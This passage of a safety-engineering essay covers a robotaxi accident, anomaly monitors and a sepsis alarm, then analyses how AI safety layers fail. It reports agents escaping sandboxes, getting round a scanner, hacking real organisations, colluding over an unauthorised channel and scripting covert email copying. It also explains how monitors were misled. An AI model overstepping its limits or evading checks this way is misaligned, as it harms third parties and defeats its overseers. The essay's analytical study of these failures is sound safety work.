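Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. In ISO's terms, the lidar's limited view was a performance insufficiency. The specification was arguably insufficient too, because the software's rules allowed the car to move without first establishing where the pedestrian was. The software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise her did not affect the response. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked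 them.

A much simpler check stopped the car. The trapped woman's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned more than the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a sign that the car could no longer drive properly. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check could not identify a trapped person, but it worked because stopping was the right response to almost anything that could cause such a mismatch.

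Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough, but she had only just landed in the lane then. Koopman takes this calculation as proof that the car could have stopped in time, which is true only if the car detects and reacts instantly. Exponent says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, since the Nissan hit her about two seconds before the car had to brake. The software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that they might collide.

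Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before this first injury to a pedestrian. A clean record of that length supports a claim of at most one such injury in about 1.7 million miles. It does not show how well the collision response works, because that component is needed only when the car has a collision, and the record apparently contained none like this one.

Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". This kind of accident is rare per mile driven. But the component has to work after collisions, and a person who has just been hit by a car is quite likely to be on the ground near it or under it. As with the shear ram, the share of off-design conditions has to be calculated over the occasions when the component is needed.

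### What changed afterwards

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because the company had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and developed an update that would have kept the car stationary.

Koopman recommends a more general rule that after a collision, a car should wait for remote staff before it moves. Cruise's staff in Arizona had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic in earlier incidents encouraged the designers to make the cars clear the lane quickly.

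A rough calculation with invented numbers supports waiting. Suppose that one pedestrian collision in twenty leaves the person under the car, and that dragging someone does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a minute. Moving at once is then on average 500 times as harmful as waiting a minute. That ratio would have to be more than 500 times too high to reverse the conclusion.

Staying still for much longer causes problems of its own, and California has begun to penalise it. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that the penalties apply after 30 minutes. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $10,000 and reports that the law also requires stronger operator support from 2028. Thirty minutes is plenty of time for someone to look at the camera images before the car moves.

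The state's motor vehicle department has also adopted new rules, which Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* summarises. Manufacturers must begin testing with a safety driver, meet standards for remote staff and report more data on collisions. They must also give first responders a two-way link with a 30-second response time. The Cruise car moved off after a twentieth of a second, so in a similar collision such a link would help only if the car stayed still until someone answered.

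The rules also allow the department to restrict where a company's cars may drive. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that in November 2026 the department barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard" there after recent incidents. Like the batch limit on the chemical vessel, such a ban removes some of the conditions the component would have to handle.

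### Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs

A ban on freeways keeps out only conditions that someone can name in advance. Engineers can try to handle other conditions with a *run-time monitor*, a program that checks whether the current input resembles the main software's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to aircraft that land by camera, explains that this might work because neural networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data. The other data may differ in appearance, such as unusual light or weather, or in content, such as an object missing from the training data.

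Protection by a monitor works in five steps:

1. Engineers train the main software and model what its normal inputs look like.
2. During operation, the monitor gives each input a score for unfamiliarity.
3. Engineers set an alarm threshold, using separate normal data to keep false alarms acceptably rare.
4. If the score passes the threshold, a supervisor program hands control to a backup.
5. The backup does something simple, such as stopping the vehicle.

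If the monitor caught every off-design input, the main software would only have to act in familiar conditions, and premise 2 would hold for it. The monitor doesn't need to determine the right response to an off-design input, and the backup may be simple enough to test thoroughly.

The first section's formula can show what an imperfect monitor achieves. Let *q* again be the share of off-design demands, *p* the main software's failure probability inside the design range and *r* its failure probability outside. The monitor catches a share *d* of off-design demands and raises a false alarm on a share *a* of the others. The backup fails with probability *b* in normal conditions and *c* in off-design ones. The overall failure probability is

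(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *a*) × *p* + *a* × *b*] + *q* × [(1 − *d*) × *r* + *d* × *c*]

Suppose that *q* is 1 per cent, *p* is one in a thousand, *r* is 1, *a* is 5 per cent and *b* is 1 per cent. The results are:

| Monitor | Backup in off-design conditions | Failures in 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.0 |
| Catches 90 per cent | Fails on 1 per cent | 2.5 |
| Catches 50 per cent | Fails on 1 per cent | 6.5 |
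| Catches 90 per cent | Fails on 50 per cent | 6.9 |

Even a mediocre monitor helps in this example, but about half of the benefit disappears if either the monitor or the backup performs badly when it is needed. The last row is realistic, because conditions that cause errors in the main software may also make the backup fail. Cruise's pull-over was a fallback manoeuvre that relied on the same obstructed lidar view. An aircraft about to land cannot stop, so its backup must be able to keep it flying safely.

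### The monitor's own tested range

Engineers measure *d* by testing the monitor on unfamiliar inputs that they have chosen. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of foggy images may catch far fewer images taken through a cracked lens. Premise 3 therefore applies to the monitor too, and detection matters most in the conditions that nobody thought to include in its tests.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured the effect of such ignorance on a monitor for software that predicts how traffic will move. The monitor builds on a classical method, CUSUM, which accumulates evidence of a change:

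new total = max(0, old total + log [P(observation after a change) / P(observation before it)])

The monitor raises the alarm when the total passes a threshold. The engineer needs both probabilities, but usually knows only what normal driving looks like. The study therefore compared monitors with full, partial and no knowledge of the new conditions.

Its main measure was the *AUROC*, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar case higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Without knowledge of the new conditions, the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.895 and the average delay before an alarm rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps. The false-alarm rate stayed stable because it depends on the model of normal driving, which had not changed.

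The study's conclusion that the system is "deployment-ready" is too strong, because a stable false-alarm rate does not measure how many dangerous changes the monitor misses. An AUROC of 0.895 means that the monitor ranks about one pair in ten wrongly, twice as many as with full knowledge. The delay also matters, because if a time step lasts a tenth of a second, 12.4 steps take longer than the 0.78 seconds between the pedestrian's landing in the Cruise car's lane and the impact.

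Easy tests can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a monitor for software that learns by trial and error. The monitor compares how likely each change in the software's surroundings is with how likely the reverse change is. In the strict test, the experimenters compared normal and abnormal moments from the same point in a run, graded the severity of the abnormal conditions without seeing the monitor's scores, and trained ten versions of the software for each environment. They also compared the monitor with control models of similar capacity.

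Under these conditions, comparing forwards and backwards did not further improve detection. One variant of the monitor raised the alarm sooner, but its AUROC and false-alarm rate did not differ significantly from those of the controls. An easier pilot test would have shown an improvement in AUROC about ten times as large as the one in the main test. A single experiment cannot show how often published results are inflated this way, but buyers of a monitor have good reason to ask what its makers compared it with.

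An operator can't set an alarm threshold from an AUROC alone, even a trustworthy one. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, tested only how well a monitor's scores ranked past runs. According to the paper, an evaluation for real use would have to set the threshold on separate data, then measure misses, false alarms and whether warnings come early enough to be useful.

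Some changes also can't be seen in any single input. If a city gradually replaces its street lights, each image may look ordinary even though the average image has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) states that monitors have to detect both individual strange inputs and such gradual shifts. A detection can be a reason to retrain the main software and the monitor, and to revise the safety case and the operational design domain. The retrained versions then need new tests, since the old results came from the previous versions.

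### A sepsis alarm at new hospitals

Hospitals have more experience than most with machine-learning alarms used outside the places where their makers tested them. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and alerts hospital staff when the score passes a threshold. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Each patient who is developing sepsis is a demand on this protective component.

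Epic's own studies of its sepsis model at three sites gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined independent studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results reflected real differences between hospitals or studies rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than random guessing, to 0.83.

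One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score may have partly reflected their suspicions. Prescribing habits can also differ between hospitals.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare them, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases it could score:

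| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But all four health systems had adjusted the new model to their own records before using it, so the results do not show how it would perform without adjustment or how much of the improvement came from the adjustment.

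A hospital cannot simply copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have missed more than the 40 per cent of cases that the comparison allowed. Even at 14, the model caught only about 42 per cent of all cases in advance, rather than 60 per cent, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis patients met the criteria before they had one.

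At Michigan, of 1,000 patients whom the model could score, 41 developed sepsis and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17 per cent of the other 959, or 163 patients, so about seven in eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Hospitals can suppress repeated alerts for the same patient, but this doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate, and staff who see mostly false alarms may stop responding to alerts.

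The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted those steps could help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new model's introduction, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

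According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. This is much easier for a sepsis alarm than for a shear ram or a flood wall, because the alarm is needed often. Michigan alone recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, enough to estimate the alarm's miss rate to within a few percentage points.

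## How safety layers around general-purpose AI behave outside tested conditions

Users can give a general-purpose AI model almost any task they can put into words, so nobody can list all the conditions under which its protective components have to work. By contrast, a hospital can count how many sepsis cases its alarm catches, because the alarm looks for one condition in one kind of patient. The protective components of an AI model, called *AI safety layers*, include training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers that screen text, monitors that track what the model does, and network isolation that limits which computers it can reach. They matter especially for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks by running programs and using online services, because an agent can do damage before anyone has read its answer.

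| Layer | Specification | Typical tested range | Ordinary changes that can lead outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model declines harmful requests and stays within the limits of its task | Prompts and simulated tasks that testers wrote | A longer conversation, new tools, a task with no permitted solution |
| Content classifier | It flags text in a prohibited category | Labelled examples in the languages and topics that its makers collected | Another language, a new topic, a much longer text |
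| Behaviour monitor | It detects that the model is overstepping a limit, then stops it or alerts someone | Records of known failures | Tasks that last for days, a new kind of work, harm spread over many steps |
| Network isolation | Programs that the model runs can reach only approved computers | The routes that engineers thought to check | A wrong setting, a shared service, a more capable model |

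Only network isolation has a specification precise enough for engineers to check mechanically, because they can list the approved computers but not every harmful request. An unchanged layer can also leave its tested range when the company puts a more capable model behind it. Untested conditions can arise by chance, but people and models may also search for them.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on hard problems for very long periods. The model had already disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. When OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured.

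In one case, OpenAI told a model to post its results from a public programming benchmark only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which asked participants to publish on GitHub, a public site for code. The *sandbox*, the closed environment in which the model ran programs, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published the results. Earlier models had found no weakness and had given up on publishing to GitHub.

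The sandbox's clean record with earlier models was therefore weak evidence of its strength. Those models had put about as little strain on it as nuclear plant staff had put on their valves by testing them in empty pipes.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions, and the model got around the scanner. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. Many safety controls check actions one at a time, which is enough for a model that takes a few steps and then reports back to its user.

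OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low-severity.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI gives no catch rate, the replays did not always lead to the same action, and the tests used the same failures that had inspired the safeguards. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop in its part of the system. It did no harm only because it timed out.

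OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should therefore begin with limited, monitored use. This has an advantage over further laboratory tests because the system faces real demands, but it works only for failures that somebody notices and can undo. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. The submission leaked a useful programming trick, but a leaked password could have spread just as fast.

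### Long conversations and long tasks

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. One possible reason is that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, as OpenAI reported in its account of the long-running model. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it within its limits for longer, but does not say by how much.

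Length increases the risk even for a model that forgets nothing. Suppose a model oversteps its limits in one action out of a thousand, independently each time. The chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

for a task of *n* actions. This is about 2 per cent for 20 actions and 86 per cent for 2,000. A test with 20-action tasks could therefore give a reassuring result for a model that will overstep in most long ones.

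The true increase may be steeper, because a model that has used up the permitted approaches has only prohibited ones left to try. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack (described later in this section), OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox when they could work longer and when the task was harder.

### Anthropic's open test environments

In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of cybersecurity tests of its Claude models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the findings. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic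 and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments.

Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four separate runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.
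- An internal research model could not reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its written reasoning concluded that the target was real.

The tests relied on the assumption that their environment was closed, which was false. This assumption resembles A1 in the relief valve's safety case, where the engineer and the chemists each expected the other to have checked the reactions. Anthropic says that validating every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them could have exposed the error sooner.

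Several layers depended on this one assumption. Anthropic had left out its usual classifiers and monitoring to measure what the model could do, which it says is safe only in a properly contained environment. The instructions also gave the model false information about where it was. A single wrong setting opened the network, left the classifiers off when they were needed, and made it harder for the model to judge its task correctly. In a fault tree, that setting would have appeared under each of these layers, like the shared power supply under the two valves.

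### Why three in 141,000 is not a failure rate

Anthropic found these three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Neither number is the right one for calculating a probability of failure on demand, so their ratio of about one in 47,000, which would be a good result for a relief valve, is not such a probability.

A demand on network isolation occurs when a program inside the test environment tries to reach a computer outside it. The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but in many of them the model may never have tried. The three incidents are cases in which a model broke into a real organisation. They exclude any case in which a model reached the internet but did nothing harmful there, even though the isolation had failed just as completely.

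Suppose, using invented numbers, that the connection was open in 1,000 of the runs and the model tried to use it in 100 of those. The isolation then failed in all 100 attempts, and the figure of one in 47,000 comes from dividing by a total that includes runs in which nothing tested the isolation.

The incidents are not independent either. They involved six runs, all in environments from the same partner, and four of the runs were on the same exercise with the same unlucky company name. They are more accurately counted as one failure with several consequences. To estimate how often such a failure occurs, Anthropic would have to count test environments with wrong network settings. Running one environment a hundred thousand times provides no more information about this than running it once.

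The count was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but another misconfiguration kept the command for ending the task from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, and along the way broke into a third party's machine.

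Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It scanned them for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any, and found no further case of similar severity. The seven runs now known amount to about one in 69 million transcripts, compared with six in 141,006 runs before. This makes the isolation look nearly 3,000 times better, although it had not changed and the rate fell because the search covered more transcripts.

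The wide search is still useful because it reduces the chance that other serious incidents remain undiscovered. The size of that reduction depends on how well the search works, and the first search missed a case.

### What was left when the isolation failed

With the network open and the classifiers off, the models' own training was the main remaining layer. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a training failure, since the models had been told that nothing was real. By September it had changed its mind and blamed two tendencies: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to continue even when this could cause harm.

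Anthropic based the revision on a closer reading of the models' actions and written reasoning, analyses of their internal activity, and *resampling*. In resampling, the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, sometimes after editing what it had seen, and tallied its next actions. They also showed individual pieces of evidence to a fresh copy of the internal research model, which classified 66 per cent of them as signs of the real internet, compared with 31 per cent in the original run.

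Resampling also made the most reassuring event less reassuring. In July, Anthropic had noted that the research model, the most recent of the three, stopped by itself. When the researchers restarted it just before that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of attempts. If the chance were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. But Anthropic thinks the attempts may depend on each other, in which case the model might never stop, and the single original run is consistent with either possibility.

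The models' behaviour also depended on details of what they read. For Opus 4.7, the researchers measured how often it interacted with the real company's system after different edits:

| Edit to the record | Runs in which the model interacted with the real system |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the company was real | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | About 23%, almost all of it reading only |
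| An instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made no difference, because the model had already described the company as real in its reasoning while still treating it as part of the exercise. A plain prohibition was effective. Instructions that allowed the research model to end a broken task without penalty also worked, and it ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target. These improvements take little effort, and they suggest that the layer was much weaker in an impossible task with vague limits than in an ordinary one.

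Before release, Anthropic had not tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. It later built one with a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. Anthropic warns against taking these rates literally, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever the models did serious harm, their reasoning also described the situation as fake, which it was. The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, since all of them faced the same kind of tester.

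A second set of tests covered ordinary programming and data work that the model could not finish without crossing its sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none. The problem therefore extended beyond hacking exercises. It also does not simply grow with a model's capability, because the newest models did best.

Safety tests can be accurate for the conditions they cover and still fail to distinguish two models that might behave quite differently elsewhere, as happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one with some exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees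 found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

Another incident involved no isolation failure, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took unauthorised actions during the test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, which summarises the reviews that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

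The institute found that Mythos 5 continued even after being told that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. This weakens one of the more hopeful results from September, when the same model stopped in the software-package case once it had unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Clear information evidently does not always stop the model.

### Classifiers and monitors on the recorded incidents

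Anthropic also ran the absent safeguards on the records of the three original incidents. The cyber classifiers screen for hacking. *Auto mode*, a feature of Anthropic's programming product, checks each action before the model carries it out and can block it. The offline monitor checks records afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

| Incident | Turns the cyber classifiers flagged | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the offline monitor |
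|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Over 40% | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Mythos 5 | Over 40% | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Internal research model | Over 40% | 7% | Flagged the incident after the model had written about the harm |

The cyber classifiers appear to work best. A single flag is enough to end a session, so they would have stopped all three sessions. When their input also included the instructions, they flagged the session within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), because the instructions described an attack exercise.

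That success is also why Anthropic does not use the classifiers in such tests. They detect hacking but not whether the target has agreed to it, and they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet. These records therefore show only how the classifiers perform on a familiar topic.

How an unfamiliar language could matter is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier catches 99 per cent of harmful requests in English and 60 per cent in a language that makes up 2 per cent of the test set. Its overall score is

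0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 98.2 per cent

A buyer who sees only this score cannot tell that the classifier misses two in five harmful requests in the other language. Testing on more English examples would make the score more precise but would not fix this weakness.

Longer tasks are also more likely to be interrupted by false alarms, even if the classifier's accuracy never changes. A classifier that raises a false alarm on one harmless turn in a thousand interrupts about 1 per cent of ten-turn conversations but 63 per cent of thousand-turn tasks. The owner then has to raise the alarm threshold, which lets more harm through, or find another safeguard for long tasks. OpenAI had a similar problem with its new monitor. It made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

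Auto mode failed on the research model because its specification was wrong, the kind of failure in the last row of the earlier table. Its instructions were not to block the intended activities of a capture-the-flag exercise, and the attack looked unusually like one, so the monitor may have done what its specification required.

The offline monitor's miss is more worrying. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor, itself a language model, accepted that description as evidence, so the same error disabled two layers. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 to about 50 per cent. But removing the reasoning is not a general solution, because the monitor flagged only the reasoning in the research model's case and would probably have missed the incident without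 the model's own comments on the harm.

Auto mode and the offline monitor each missed a different incident, so together they would have detected all three. Littlewood and Miller's formula predicts fewer joint failures when the conditions that are hard for one design are easier for the other. The incidents fit that pattern, but three are far too few to establish it. Anthropic says that the new blocking monitors it built after the incidents catch these behaviours reliably, but the tests contain the cases that the designers already had in mind.

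### The monitors OpenAI did not apply

OpenAI had a larger incident of its own in the same month. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a channel they were not supposed to have. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

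In its technical report, OpenAI lists several safeguards that it uses in its products and had not applied here:

| Safeguard | Why it was absent | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block dangerous cyber tasks | OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capability | They would have flagged the high-risk responses |
| The product's system prompt, standing instructions that include staying within bounds, and the software around the model | Research models run with simpler, generic prompts | In preliminary experiments, attacks on infrastructure became up to 100 times rarer, or more |
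| *Auto-review*, in which another model checks risky actions | It belongs to the product, not to the research set-up | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | OpenAI had concentrated it on internal programming work rather than research | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach |

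Leaving out the classifiers was reasonable for a capability test, because their interruptions would hide what the model can do. But OpenAI could have run a monitor that sends alerts without interrupting the model, since that would not lower the score. It has since extended monitoring to training and evaluations.

The right-hand column consists of OpenAI's own findings, made after the company knew what to look for. They also concern detection, and detection was not the only thing missing. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. An alarm protects only if

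P(it sounds) × P(someone acts on it in time)

is high. If a monitor catches 95 per cent of serious cases and staff stop half of those, more than half still continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. This changes what happens in doubtful cases, which on 27 June was that the run continued.

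### How OpenAI's isolation failed

OpenAI's test environment, unlike Anthropic's, had no open connection to the internet. The agents got the software packages they needed from a shared internal service. This service could reach the internet and had flaws that nobody had yet discovered, but OpenAI had assumed that an agent without direct access was isolated. Agents could also use the service to pass notes to each other, although they were supposed to work separately.

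| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises the alarm, but the evaluation continues |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the service, and shut it down |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI blocks the known weaknesses and restricts the agents' requests |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
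| 8 July | Agents begin to reach the internet through a different, unknown weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation and discover the connection |

The repair in early July fixed the weaknesses staff had seen, but the agents found another within about a day of restarting. A repaired valve handles much the same fluid as before, whereas these agents kept trying different routes, so OpenAI learned little about the other routes by closing one. OpenAI later removed the service from this environment altogether, which did not require finding every flaw.

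The tasks made such attempts more likely. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and outside researchers had claimed that some were impossible. These 198 made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their improvised channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. As with the shear ram on a burning rig, the protective component tended to be needed in situations it could not handle.

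The layers were connected here too. The internal model behind most of the activity was in training during the weeks when agents could already reach the internet and leave each other notes. OpenAI found that this training run sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings, and that the model probed more as the run went on. The leak in the isolation had therefore helped make the model more inclined to look for others. An analyst who estimated the two layers' failure rates separately and multiplied them would have missed this dependence.

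### Outside reviews and later disclosures

METR's investigation confirms the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but not OpenAI's claims about its safeguards. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and checking OpenAI's report was outside their remit. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from what METR's report discloses.

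Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation of its own four incidents. It went further in October when, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, it gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its internal risk teams and allowed METR to publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This makes it easier for outsiders to check which safeguards were running and when, instead of relying on the companies' accounts in the public reports.

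Evaluators can also miss incidents in their own tests. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but Anthropic's first scan had also seemed complete until someone assembled the transcripts for another purpose.

A disclosure in November concerned a more ordinary change of conditions. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that after its context (the text it had available to work from) was reset, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training the model to resist *prompt injections*, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. If so, the training created a new danger that tests run before it could not have revealed.

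## Whether fault trees, margins and safety cases carry over to AI safety layers

An obvious remedy after incidents like these is to add more layers. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI companies to have "layers of redundancy" like those of nuclear plants. OpenAI already uses several layers, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes three that are supposed to reinforce each other: alignment training makes harmful actions less likely, security measures limit what a model can reach, and monitoring detects the harmful actions that still occur. A fault tree can show how much more protection three such layers provide than one.

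### Fault trees when the layers share a model

Consider a fault tree whose top event is an agent damaging a stranger's computer system. Three events must occur together (an AND gate): the model attempts the harmful action, the isolation lets it through, and the monitoring fails to stop it. Suppose the model attempts it in one run in 100, the isolation fails on one attempt in 100, and the monitoring fails on one in 10. If the failures are independent, harm occurs in one run in 100,000. At this rate, the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would include about 4,800 cases of harm. Developers therefore need very small joint probabilities, and multiplication is a tempting way to get them.

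Premise 4, that components fail independently, is doubtful here because the layers may share a base model, the general-purpose network that a developer adapts for different jobs. OpenAI expects models to take over most security work soon, including defence against other models. If the agent and its monitor come from the same base model, a false argument that convinces one is likely to convince the other. A shared base model probably makes the same inputs hard for both layers. Eckhardt and Lee's result would then apply, and multiplying the layers' failure probabilities would understate how often they fail together.

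Faults can also spread through training data. A misaligned model may write training examples for other models or grade their answers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use so that they can remove the effects. The owner of a reactor with one defective relay needs a similar record to find the other relays from the same batch. An analyst can use the record to identify which components belong under the same basic event in a fault tree, though it doesn't prevent them from failing together.

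Some layers that look like backups for each other are not. In OpenAI's newer monitoring, as Help Net Security describes it, classifiers inspect the model's activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of events. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, a case that the classifiers miss is lost. Suppose the classifiers catch 95 per cent of harmful cases and the investigators confirm 95 per cent of those. Together they catch

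0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 90 per cent

which is less than the classifiers alone. The investigators are still useful because they remove false alarms, but the two failures belong under an OR gate.

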